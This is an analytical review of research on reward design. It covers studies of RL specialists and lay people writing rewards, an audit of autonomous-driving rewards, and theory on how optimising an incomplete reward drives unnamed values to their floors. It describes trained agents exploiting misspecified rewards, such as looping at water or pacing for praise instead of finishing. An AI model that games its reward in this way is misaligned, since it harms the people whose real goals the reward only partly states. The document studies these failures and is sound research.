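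Booth and colleagues conclude that this lack of attention to totals was the main cause of the invalid rewards. They add that earlier research found the same short-sightedness in lay people who train agents by giving feedback.

The explanation fits the individual errors well, but the counts do not establish it. Booth and colleagues don't report how many people in each group wrote valid rewards. All but five participants ranked states, so at least nine of the 14 rewards that were valid everywhere came from people who did. Ranking therefore often produces a reward that works. At least four people must have both ranked states and mentioned accumulation, and one participant who understood accumulation still wrote an invalid reward, as the next part shows. The notebook may have encouraged ranking, because participants had to give a number for each of four named states. It is unclear from the study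 whether the same people would rank states when writing reward code for a robot.

Other themes describe how participants made decisions. Some relied on folklore, like P25, who had heard that reward scaling is important. Others reasoned from the task, tested a hypothesis, followed their intuition, tried things at random or kept adjusting. Many switched between approaches. About half named a specific error before at least one of their edits. P28, by contrast, picked an "arbitrary small value" for one of the four states.

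Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two kept their first one throughout. Twenty-nine of the 30 (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Shaping is a reasonable habit for people whose usual tasks are too hard to learn without it. Booth and colleagues note that shaped rewards also let many algorithms solve this task faster, but each change could alter which policy was best.

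### Participant P23's reward by hand

P23 explained that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet Booth and colleagues list P23's reward as [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for that state. They don't say when in the session P23 made the remark. They found that the reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners and invalid when they are in opposite ones.

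The paper does not show the arithmetic behind this, and the simplified calculation here is not taken from it. The calculation uses the average reward per step over a long time and ignores discounting. It assumes that thirst never returns on the same step as a drink and that the agent turns back as soon as it gets thirsty.

An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns 0.5 per step. It could instead repeatedly drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns and walk back. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so an agent that reaches the food without getting thirsty can eat for ten steps on average, the last of which leaves it thirsty. On the 4 × 4 grid, the food is 3 to 9 steps from the water.

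| Part of the cycle | Reward per step | Steps if food is 3 away | Steps if food is 9 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Walk to the food, not thirsty | 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Eat, still not thirsty | 1.0 | 9 | 9 |
| Eat, thirst returns | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | 3 | 9 |
| Total reward | | 11.35 over 17 steps | 14.05 over 29 steps |
| Average per step | | 0.67 | 0.48 |

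Even a successful long trip earns slightly less per step than standing at the water. Many trips also fail because the agent gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back without eating, which happens on 27% of the short trips and 61% of the long ones. Including the failed trips lowers the averages to 0.62 for the short distance and 0.39 for the long one. Staying at the water earns 0.5, so the agent should make the short trip but not the long one.

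A formula gives the break-even distance. Let q = 0.9^d be the chance of walking d steps without getting thirsty. The walk out pays 0.5 per step, the same as staying, until thirst strikes. If the agent arrives, it earns 0.5 more than it would at the water on each of nine steps, a gain of 4.5. Each step on which it is both hungry and thirsty costs it 0.55 compared with staying. A trip contains 11(1 − q) such steps on average: 10(1 − q) for the walk back, plus the step on which thirst strikes if that happens before the agent reaches the food. So

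average gain from a trip = 4.5q − 0.55 × 11(1 − q)

This is +1.64 at 3 steps and −1.96 at 9 steps. It is positive up to 5 steps and negative from 6 onwards.

The simplifications do not change the result. If thirst can return on the same step as a drink, staying at the water earns 0.445 per step instead of 0.5, and the long trip still earns less, about 0.38. The break-even point moves out by one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the water is still better when the food is 9 steps away.

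An earlier example, [−1, 0.5, 0.5, 1], failed in a similar way, but its penalty for being hungry and thirsty was twenty times as large. P23 cut that penalty to almost nothing, and the reward was still invalid because the agent gave up 0.5 per step by leaving the water. Lowering the second number from 0.5 to 0.25 would have made the long trip worthwhile. Both values rank the states equally sensibly, so P23 could not have found the right one by thinking about which states are better. P23 needed to compare the total rewards of two whole behaviours at the largest distance.

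P23 might have been content with the reward anyway, because the bonus depended on the trained agent's score and not on whether the reward was valid. By the same arithmetic, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], the reward that did well with DDQN in the simulations, also makes staying at the water the best policy on the 6 × 6 grid, where the longest distance is 16 steps. A participant who used DDQN and wanted the $10 could reasonably have submitted this reward.

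### How many specialists overfit

The second main result is that, among the 22 participants who tried more than one reward and whose final reward was valid at least for adjacent corners, 15 (68%) overfit their rewards. For every reward these participants had tried, the researchers trained ten agents with each of DDQN, A2C and PPO, for 5,000 episodes and with standard settings. They counted a participant as having overfit if any discarded reward beat the final one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger (4 steps per 200-step episode) under any of the three algorithms.

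The most striking case is P20, who tried the reward function [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and later submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, the first scored 138,092 and the second scored 1,031.

However, the 68% is hard to interpret because this test doesn't match the definition of overfitting. The definition requires an overfit reward to perform better in the contexts where its designer tuned it, but Booth and colleagues tested rewards only across the wider range. They discarded the algorithms and settings that participants had chosen, because everything in a session could change at once and they wanted a common basis for comparison. A participant who simply picked a worse reward, perhaps after one lucky run, therefore counts as having overfit.

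P20's case shows another effect of discarding the settings. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the earlier one, so the two differ mostly in scale. Scale does not affect the best policy, but large rewards can destabilize the training of a neural network whose learning rate suits smaller ones. P20 may have chosen a learning rate to match the larger rewards, and the test would have discarded it. If so, the reward was overfitted to P20's settings, in the sense of the definition, but it might have worked with them.

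The rule also gives luck many opportunities. Someone with four rewards has three discarded ones to compare with the final one under three algorithms, which makes nine comparisons, and a single large gap is enough. Suppose that chance alone produced such a gap in one comparison out of ten and that the comparisons were independent. Then 61% of participants would count as having overfit even if all their rewards were equally good. Both assumptions are only illustrative, but gaps of this size by chance are plausible, since the average for one reward in the simulations fell by about 90,000 when the team repeated the experiment with 30 new agents. (That reward was an extreme case, so a fall was likely.)

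Booth and colleagues give a stricter measure in an appendix. It compares each reward's average score over all three algorithms, with the same threshold of 20,000. By this measure 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfit. The 24 include the two who tried only one reward and so could not have overfit, and without them the share is half. (The appendix excludes six participants because their rewards were invalid even for the easiest placement, while the main results imply five.)

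The appendix gives P28 as an example. P28's final reward averaged 8,793 across the algorithms, while another that P28 had tried averaged 35,367. These are about 2 and 7 steps without hunger per episode, so even the better reward did poorly.

There is fairly good evidence that about half of these specialists had already tried a reward that would have worked better across standard algorithms than the one they submitted. They may have rejected it because they had tuned the final reward too closely to their own set-up, but the evidence for this is weaker.

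### Early training curves

In her doctoral thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, Booth (2024) summarises the study as finding that experts write rewards with a particular algorithm in mind and often write rewards that fail to express what they want. People sometimes also cite the study as evidence that reward designers judge a reward from early training curves and stop before the result is reliable, but Booth and colleagues report no such finding in the results or in the appendices on the survey, the session and the overfitting measures.

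The idea that participants relied too much on early training results probably comes from the set-up. Participants watched graphs grow during training, could stop a run whenever they liked, and had less than an hour, so some may well have judged rewards on short runs. In the survey, 12 of 24 practitioners said they had evaluated a reward by watching the agent during a training session that then continued. Neither point shows that people relied too much on early results. To show that, someone would have to record when each participant stopped a run, what they concluded from it, and whether longer training would have reversed that conclusion. Booth and colleagues publish no such comparison. The complete list of themes is in separate supplementary material, so anyone who makes the claim should cite a specific theme there.

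Any excessive trust in the study also differed somewhat from the kind that worries people outside the laboratory, because the first graph showed the true score, which most designers don't have. A participant whose agent was earning a high return at the water could see on the same screen that it was not eating. The study therefore provides little evidence about designers who see only the return from their own reward.

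### What the sample and the task allow

Of the 30 participants, 29 were students and one was a recent graduate. Passing an in-depth course was enough to qualify, so some may have designed few rewards before the session. Booth and colleagues don't break the results down by experience, so readers can't tell whether the doctoral students did better than the undergraduates. At the end, participants were asked how closely the session resembled their usual way of training agents. Their answers would help readers judge how far the findings apply outside the study, but the published results don't include them.

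The researchers list their use of a single gridworld as a limitation. They also note that they could assume a known measure of success, which is hard to specify in many real problems.

The task was easier than real work in some ways, because the reward had only four numbers, the world was tiny, the true score was on the screen, and the simplest possible reward was correct. It was harder in other ways, because participants had an hour, somebody watched them, the task was probably new to most of them, and food and water moved between runs. A designer with weeks to spend might find the fault at the far corners, or might never test them. The 53% is therefore a result for this task, not an estimate of how many real rewards are invalid.

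The study shows that training in reinforcement learning is not enough to prevent these errors. Most participants could have written down the formula for the return, but most still set the four numbers mainly by asking which states were good. The study can't show whether people without that training do worse, because Booth and colleagues gave the task only to people who had it.

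## Experiments with people who have no training in the field

Among studies of members of the public, *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) is the closest to the gridworld study. The researchers asked people to instruct a simulated robot both by naming a goal and by writing a reward, and compared how often each kind of instruction was correct. They expected goals to be correct more often, since people talk about goals every day.

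The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Fifteen people wrote goals and rewards in the main study. Ten had never taken a course in AI, but five had, and one rated their own knowledge of AI as expert.

### Goals against rewards

In one task a robot carried a suitcase across a workspace, in another it stacked blocks, and in a third a self-driving car had to deliver a passenger and keep its battery charged. Each task was deterministic, with six or seven facts that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, one of which ended the task.

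A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward was a table in which the participant could write a number for each pair of fact and action. Each time the robot acted, it earned the sum of that action's numbers for all the facts that were true at that moment. For example, if a participant wrote 50 for the exit action and "the robot is holding the suitcase", the robot earned 50 by ending the task with the suitcase in its hand.

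Participants first saw a demonstration of each method. The reward demonstration showed the points adding up as the robot moved. Participants then watched a video of a new behaviour and wrote a goal and a reward meant to produce it. Rani and colleagues checked each goal against the correct list. To check each reward, they used value iteration, a standard algorithm that computes the best policy directly from the rules of the task, so luck in training could not affect the result. They counted a reward as correct if that policy did what the video showed.

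They ran the experiment again with two changes, for reasons that the results explain. The counts here follow from the published percentages.

| Study | Answers of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45 (15 people, three tasks) | 8 (18%) | 21 (47%) |
| Videos also showed facts becoming false | 15 (5 people, three tasks) | 11 (73%) | 10 (67%) |
| Scores for facts alone, without actions | 15 (15 people, one task) | 10 (67%) | 10 (67%) |

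Participants in the main study did poorly at writing goals largely because they included facts that were true halfway through the video but not at the end. For example, they listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by then. Such a fact can't be true at the same time as the rest of the goal. A reward can still work with this mistake, because it can give the robot credit for intermediate steps. When new videos showed which facts had become false, five new participants got 73% of their goals right. The main study therefore shows that its participants misunderstood what a goal was, not that rewards are easier to write than goals.

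In the third version, which used only the suitcase task, participants gave each fact a score and didn't have to think about actions. Rani and colleagues conclude that actions had helped people write rewards. Their figures hardly support this, since the share of correct rewards was higher without actions (67%) than with them (47%), though the participants were different and there was only one task.

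The samples are small, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Ten correct answers from 15 people are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 85%. The main study's 45 answers came from only 15 people, so they are not 45 independent observations. Rani and colleagues found no advantage for goals, but this does not show that the two methods are equally hard.

Writing rewards took more effort than writing goals. Participants spent an average of 149 seconds on a reward and 82 on a goal, and they rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals. Most of them (87%) found goals easier. Participants also rated their own performance higher with goals, at 14.2 compared with 10.2 for rewards. (This assumes that a high rating meant success, which fits the even higher ratings in an easier task described next.) Yet they got 21 rewards right and only 8 goals,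 so they were more confident in the type of answer they got wrong more often.

Another 15 people did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos matched a correct goal or reward. They chose correctly for 41 of 45 rewards (91%) and 42 of 45 goals (93%), compared with the third expected from guessing. People could therefore read a small table of rewards much more reliably than others could write one, although the score also depends on how plausible the wrong videos were.

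### Too much rather than too little

Rani and colleagues had also predicted that participants would specify too little. They call a correct reward overspecified if it contains more non-zero numbers than the shortest reward that singles out the behaviour, and underspecified if other behaviours earn just as much. Of the 41 correct rewards in the three studies, 36 were overspecified, four were underspecified and one was as short as possible. Similarly, 27 of the 29 correct goals named more facts than they needed.

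The wrong goals in the main study show the same pattern, but the paper reports them inconsistently. According to the text, 75% of them included facts that did not belong, and 0.027% left facts out. There were 37 wrong goals, so the second figure should presumably be 2.7%, or one goal. The main results table, however, labels all the wrong goals and rewards as cases where the participant "gave subset". The label is probably wrong, because the text describes in detail how people added facts.

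These results count against the idea that lay people's main mistake is leaving out conditions. But the participants had just watched the behaviour they had to describe and chose from a short list of facts on the screen, so they were unlikely to forget a side condition.

Extra numbers also did no harm in the experiment, as long as value iteration still produced the right behaviour. In principle, very few numbers are enough. Rani and colleagues give a recipe that turns any goal into a reward function by rewarding the exit action once for each true goal fact and rewarding nothing else. The discount factor then encourages the agent to finish quickly.

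This recipe works for a goal with one fact but can fail with two, a case their short proof misses. The rewards for the two facts add up, so an agent that exits with only one of them true still gets half the total. Suppose that each fact gives a reward of 10, one is true from the start, and making the other true takes seven steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, exiting at once is worth 10 and finishing is worth 20 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 9.6, so the best policy is to exit immediately. At 0.99, finishing is worth 18.6 and the recipe works. Rani and colleagues do not report the discount factor they used in their check, so readers can't tell whether some participants wrote rewards that would have passed at another value.

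### Why the lay and specialist failure rates do not compare

In the main study, 24 of the 45 rewards written by lay participants (53%) were wrong. The RL specialists in the gridworld study by Booth and colleagues had the same failure rate, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that training makes no difference.

The lay participants saw the behaviour they had to produce, and their environment was deterministic. The specialists had only the rules and a score, so they had to work out what a good agent would do, which was hard because the agent's thirst returned at random.

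The checks also differed in strictness. A lay participant's reward passed if its best policy repeated one sequence of actions from one starting point, while a specialist's reward had to work in all twelve placements of food and water. Which group looks better depends on which results are compared. The specialists' failure rate would have been 17% if Booth and colleagues had tested only adjacent corners, and the lay rate would have been 33% if Rani and colleagues had run only their follow-up studies.

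Rani and colleagues also write that agents in their tasks could not get stuck in loops, so the lay participants never had to guard against anything like the endless drinking that made many of the specialists' rewards invalid.

The specialists had nearly an hour and could train agents on each reward and watch the true score. The lay participants spent about two and a half minutes on each reward and submitted it untested. To find out whether training in the field helps, researchers would have to give both groups the same task and apply the same check. The main study by Rani and colleagues allows this comparison on a small scale, since five of its participants had taken an AI course and ten had not, but they do not report the two groups' results separately.

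### Rewards given while the agent learns

Other researchers have studied what lay people do when loops are possible. In these experiments, people watch an agent and reward or punish it as it acts, instead of writing a reward function in advance. In some designs, a program learns to predict their rewards and uses its predictions as the reward function. People still decide what each step is worth, and the agent may still maximise the total reward.

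In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) first examined how people use reward to train agents. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game had given more reward than punishment.

This generosity does no harm if the agent considers only the next reward (a discount factor of 0), because it then does what the trainer likes best at each moment. An agent that looks further ahead can repeat a rewarded loop, like the bicycle that rode in circles. At a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step has a total discounted value of about 50. Reaching the goal ends the episode and all further reward, so the agent does better to keep looping unless the reward for finishing is very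 large.

Knox and Stone recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where few workers are likely to have studied reinforcement learning. They told the workers to teach a simulated robot "to find the water as fast as possible" in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The trainers pressed one key to give a reward of +1 and another to give −1, but did not know these values. Each trainer taught an agent that used one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. After the researchers removed unusable sessions, 42 trainers remained.

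The agents reached the water less often as the discount factor rose. For 35 of the 42 trainers (83%), the learned reward function contained at least one loop with a positive total reward, so an agent with a discount factor of 1 would never have finished. Even among the trainers who mostly punished the robot, half created such a loop.

Some trainers adapted to their agents. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer at 0.9 complained that only the punishment key seemed to work. These trainers had noticed that something was wrong, but most still failed to remove every loop.

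Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted agents for tasks that end at a goal. Such an agent can't learn that reaching the water is the goal, so the trainer has to approve every step. Knox and Stone also tried a remedy that the trainer doesn't need to know about. Whenever the robot reached the water, the program sent it back to the start without ending the episode, and counted the rewards that followed. Finishing no longer cut off the reward, and agents at every discount factor below 1 did about equally well.

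The far-sighted agents had also learned more. Knox and Stone tested the successful agents by blocking the usual route two squares before the water. At a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way. At 0.9, only 1 of 14 did, and at lower values none did.

This remedy depended on an algorithm that recalculated the value of every square many times between moves, which is impractical in a large world. When Knox and Stone replaced it with one that concentrated on squares near the robot, the robot tended to return to squares where it had already been rewarded. The median number of steps before it first reached the water rose from 70 to 250. So whether the same lay person's rewards work can depend on how someone else set up the learner.

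### Rewards as messages

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked why people reward learners as they do. A teacher may see a reward as something the learner wants to collect, or as a message meaning "that was the right thing to do". These views lead to different rewards in a task with several steps, because only a teacher who holds the first view has to worry that the learner will go back and earn the same reward again.

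In their first experiment, 39 people on Mechanical Turk trained virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering a garden. Each of 24 dogs took a single step on a grid of nine tiles, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The researchers also asked participants which sequences of punishments and rewards a dog would prefer to nothing, and used the answers to identify loops that the participant would consider worthwhile for the dog. The responses of 36 of the 39 participants contained at least one such loop.

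The responses fell mainly into two groups. Fifteen participants rewarded steps in the right direction and punished steps in the wrong one. Sixteen rewarded almost any step onto the path, even backward ones, and punished steps into the garden. The second group were judging where the dog stood, much as most of the RL specialists had ranked hunger and thirst. Most of them knew that the dog had to reach the house, since 11 of the 16 had written this before they started.

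People created a loop about as often when the scale consisted of shocks and biscuits (36 of 40) as when it consisted of scolding and praise (35 of 40).

People might notice the problem when a learner exploits it, so Ho and colleagues next had 180 participants teach dogs that actually learned. Each dog was controlled by one of six programs. Four maximised reward, and the other two treated each response as evidence about which behaviour the teacher had in mind. Training lasted ten "days" of up to ten steps each.

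All the dogs learned to stay on the path. The dogs that interpreted messages also learned to go into the house, but the dogs that maximised reward walked up and down the path collecting praise instead. Participants did not reduce their praise for the reward-maximising dogs, and gave slightly more to those that were best at planning ahead to collect it. The result was similar in a second version where the dogs never moved at random, and in a third where the learners were children.

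In simulations, a teacher who rewarded only entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden succeeded with all six programs, so the task could be taught. This feedback is close to a sparse reward with a few penalties, and hardly anyone came up with it unaided.

These experiments suggest a reason why lay people's rewards go wrong in tasks with several steps. A person who writes a bonus for each step towards the goal may be describing good progress to a reader who already understands that the goal matters, but a program that maximises total reward works only from the rewards. However, the participants believed they were teaching a dog or a child, and nobody told them that the learner was adding up points, so the results don't show what people would do if someone had explained this.

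### Judging whether an agent has improved

A designer who notices a fault still has to decide whether the next version is better. Most of the practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed did this by watching the trained agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested how well lay people can judge this after giving their own feedback.

The researchers recruited 308 people on Prolific and analysed results from 280. The agent moved around a grid and earned 4 points for picking up a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for picking up a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every move. Participants learned these rules, passed a quiz and played three games themselves, so they knew the true objective exactly.

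In each of the five rounds that followed, they watched the agent play on one board and marked the moves where they would have acted differently. The program then chose a policy that agreed with as many of the corrections as possible. It chose from a small bank of policies trained in advance and did not retrain the agent. The instructions warned participants that such an update could make the agent better or worse.

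Sixty-nine people then read only that the program had updated the agent, and could not choose between the old and new policies. The others saw both policies side by side and decided which to keep. Of these, 62 compared them on the same board as before, 76 on a random board, and 73 on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the participant kept the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards. In the group without a choice, 65% of the updates were improvements by this measure. When an update did not improve the agent, people who had seen the same board again chose correctly only 42% of the time, so they usually accepted the update. People who had seen the board with the largest difference chose correctly 73% of the time. When an update did help, the two groups chose correctly about equally often.

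The statistical tests treat each choice as independent, although each person made up to five. This makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are, but the gap of 31 percentage points is large.

Solomon and colleagues explain the 42% by people's tendency to assume that their feedback helped. That is probably part of the reason, but the participants also saw misleading evidence. The program had picked the new policy to fit corrections on one board. In the group without a choice, 74% of updates improved the score on that board, but only 65% improved it over all 18. Some updates must therefore have helped on the board that people saw and done harm elsewhere. Someone who accepted one of those updates had correctly judged what was on the screen. The RL specialists who never trained an agent with food and water in opposite corners were in a similar position.

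The people who saw the same board again also gave higher ratings than the group with the most revealing board (5.06 against 4.55) to the statement that the comparison had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent's behaviour. Choosing a display by how helpful users said it was would therefore have favoured the one that left them worse at spotting harmful updates.

The most revealing board is hard to find in practice, because the program chose it by calculating both policies' true scores on every board. A designer who could do that would already know which policy was better. She could instead look for situations where the two policies behave most differently, but Solomon and colleagues did not test this. Their participants corrected individual moves rather than writing rewards, so the experiment measures only how well people judge the result.

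## Audits and theory: the conditions that rewards leave out

The people in these experiments had little chance to forget a condition, because the task came with a score, a list of facts or a video of the right behaviour. Someone who writes a reward for a self-driving car has none of these aids and cares about many things. Audits of published driving rewards are therefore a better place to look for missing conditions.

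### Nineteen papers on autonomous driving

The emails about trial and error mentioned earlier come from such an audit, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023). The team collected every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues, for a total of 19. They arbitrarily chose ten to study more closely and emailed the authors for details missing from the papers. All the rewards came from published research, so the audit, like the gridworld study, is about specialists.

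The team applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first five shows a fault in the reward, while failing the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely gave a guarantee |
| 2. Wrong preferences | The reward ranks two drives in the opposite order from people | 7 of 9 |
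| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents have a bad habit that the reward pays for | None blatant, one subtle |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that people value | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count given |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's performance | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
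| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor or what ends an episode | 9 of 10 |

Checks 2 and 3 cover nine papers because cars apparently could not collide in the tenth.

One shaped reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In a racing game, the reward favoured the middle of the track, so the car stayed there instead of taking the fastest line.

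The check for missing attributes comes closest to testing for forgotten side conditions, but it is also the least objective. Knox and colleagues listed eight things that a driving reward should cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. They judged whether each reward covered all eight, an exercise they call highly subjective. Most of the rewards covered time, collisions and progress. All 10 missed at least one attribute, but this partly reflects the length of the list, since few rewards of any kind would cover all eight. The second and third checks are more objective because anyone can redo the arithmetic.

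### When staying parked is better than driving

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. For example, the reward function in the paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes gets 501 and the parked car gets 0. Six other reward functions also score the crashing car higher.

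The third check is stricter and asks how often a car could crash before the reward preferred that it stay parked. One of the two rewards that passed the second check came from Isele and colleagues, who trained a car to cross an intersection. The car got −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that the episode ends after 20, and they ignored discounting:

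- Successful crossing: 20 steps × −0.01 + 1 = 0.8
- Crash halfway: 10 steps × −0.01 − 10 = −10.1
- Staying put: 100 steps × −0.01 = −1

If the car succeeds with probability p, driving and staying put have the same expected reward when 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 0.835. Driving therefore earns more on average than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is about one collision every 110 metres.

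The reward still favours fewer crashes, so training need not produce a car that crashes on every sixth crossing. The best policy avoids any crash it can prevent with little delay, but the reward limits how long it will wait to be safe. Waiting one more second lowers the reward by 0.05, and crashing instead of crossing successfully lowers it by 10.9. Waiting therefore raises the expected reward only if it reduces the chance of a crash by more than 0.05/10.9, or about 1 in 220. An agent that maximises this reward would accept a smaller risk than that to save a second.

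Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a collision about once per kilometre would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The comparison is rough, since the human figures count only collisions reported to the police and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

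By the same arithmetic, the collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require even the drunk teenager's safety record. With a penalty that large, an agent that still drives badly would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### A model of the unnamed condition

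Most of these rewards did penalise collisions, but too lightly. An attribute that the reward leaves out has no weight at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when that leads to harm. Their model has a person and a robot, and it rests on five premises:

1. The person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
2. Resources are limited. Once the world is at its limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall.
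3. The reward names only some of the attributes, and it rises with each one that it names.
4. The robot keeps going until the reward is as high as the limits allow. It has no other connection to what the person wants.
5. The reward never changes.

Therefore, if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a named attribute, and get a higher reward.

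Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The person cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the system's value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The starting values in the table are illustrative, and the two attributes in each pair stay equal.

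| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot does what the person hoped for, and the true value rises by a quarter because revenue and engagement were scarce while diversity and well-being were plentiful. After the balanced point, the reward keeps rising but the true value falls. The last 0.14 gain in reward comes with a 1.86 drop in true value.

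The loss is small here because no attribute can go below zero. Suppose instead that two attributes can total at most 10 and that an amount x of either is worth 1 − 2⁻ˣ, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. An even split is worth 1.94. If the reward includes only one attribute and the other can fall to 0, the robot ends at a value of about 1. If the other can fall to −10, it ends at about −1,022. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, the value falls below any given level if some omitted attribute has a low enough floor and if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns like those in this example are one way to meet the second condition.

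The motorway experiment by Pan and colleagues is a good match, since their reward named average speed but not the length of the commute.

### Which premises can fail

The theorem holds only where its premises do, and several of them are doubtful in practice. The second premise assumes that every attribute uses up some of the same limited resources, but a condition the reward omits may not compete with the ones it names. For example, a delivery robot gains nothing by knocking over a lamp far from its route, so the lamp stays standing even if the reward doesn't mention it.

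The robot may also stop early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a small amount of optimisation is sure to help if the reward includes the attributes that matter most at the moment and the robot lowers an omitted attribute only to raise an included one. In the table, this holds from the start to the balanced point.

The person may change the reward along the way. If she switched to rewarding diversity and well-being whenever they became scarce, the value would stay high. The proof requires that the robot change the world slowly compared with how often she steps in and, again, that it waste nothing. If the robot could be wasteful, it could ruin an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Trial-and-error design is a form of this updating, but it protects only the conditions that the designer monitors.

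Finally, if the robot could hold constant every attribute that the reward leaves out, each gain in reward would be a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to arrange, because there are many such attributes and nobody has written them down.

### Why a worker walks around the vase

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts for decades. A complete contract would say what each side must do in every possible situation, and almost nobody can write one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) match the reasons contracts are incomplete to the reasons rewards are misspecified. People can't think of every situation, and working out and writing down more terms takes effort. Courts can't check some facts, much as programs can't learn from some rewards. The parties may also leave gaps on purpose because they plan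 to renegotiate, as designers plan to revise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

People cope with incomplete contracts because the written terms are only part of the agreement. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her way. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around this one because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not think a general rule against changing the surroundings would solve this. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those patients.

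Their comparison also implies that adding an accurate term to a reward can make it worse. If an employer can measure only part of a job, paying generously for that part can make the rest worse. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, if nobody can write a good reward for a car being considerate to other drivers, it may be better to reward the car less for speed.

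All of this is argument by analogy, with no data on people who write rewards. The analogy is also imperfect, since implied terms in human contracts don't always protect the employer. In another cited example, a repair shop pays its mechanics for each completed repair, and the mechanics mislead customers about what needs fixing.

### Reading a reward as evidence

If reward designers can't write down everything they want, a program could treat the reward as evidence of what they want instead of as an instruction. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced this idea. Its premise is that people tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In other situations, the same reward gives little information about what they want.

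Their example is a robot that must reach a target, preferably over dirt and not over grass. Its designer, Alice, tests it in a world of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. The robot then goes to work in a world where 5% of the squares are lava. It considers many candidates w for what Alice really wants, where each candidate gives a weight to every type of ground, and rates each one by

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

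P(w) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand. φ lists how much of each type of ground the robot crosses in the test world when it follows the written reward, so w·φ is how much Alice would like that behaviour if w were what she wanted. β is how good a designer she is assumed to be, and Z(w) corrects for candidates that would give a high score to almost any behaviour.

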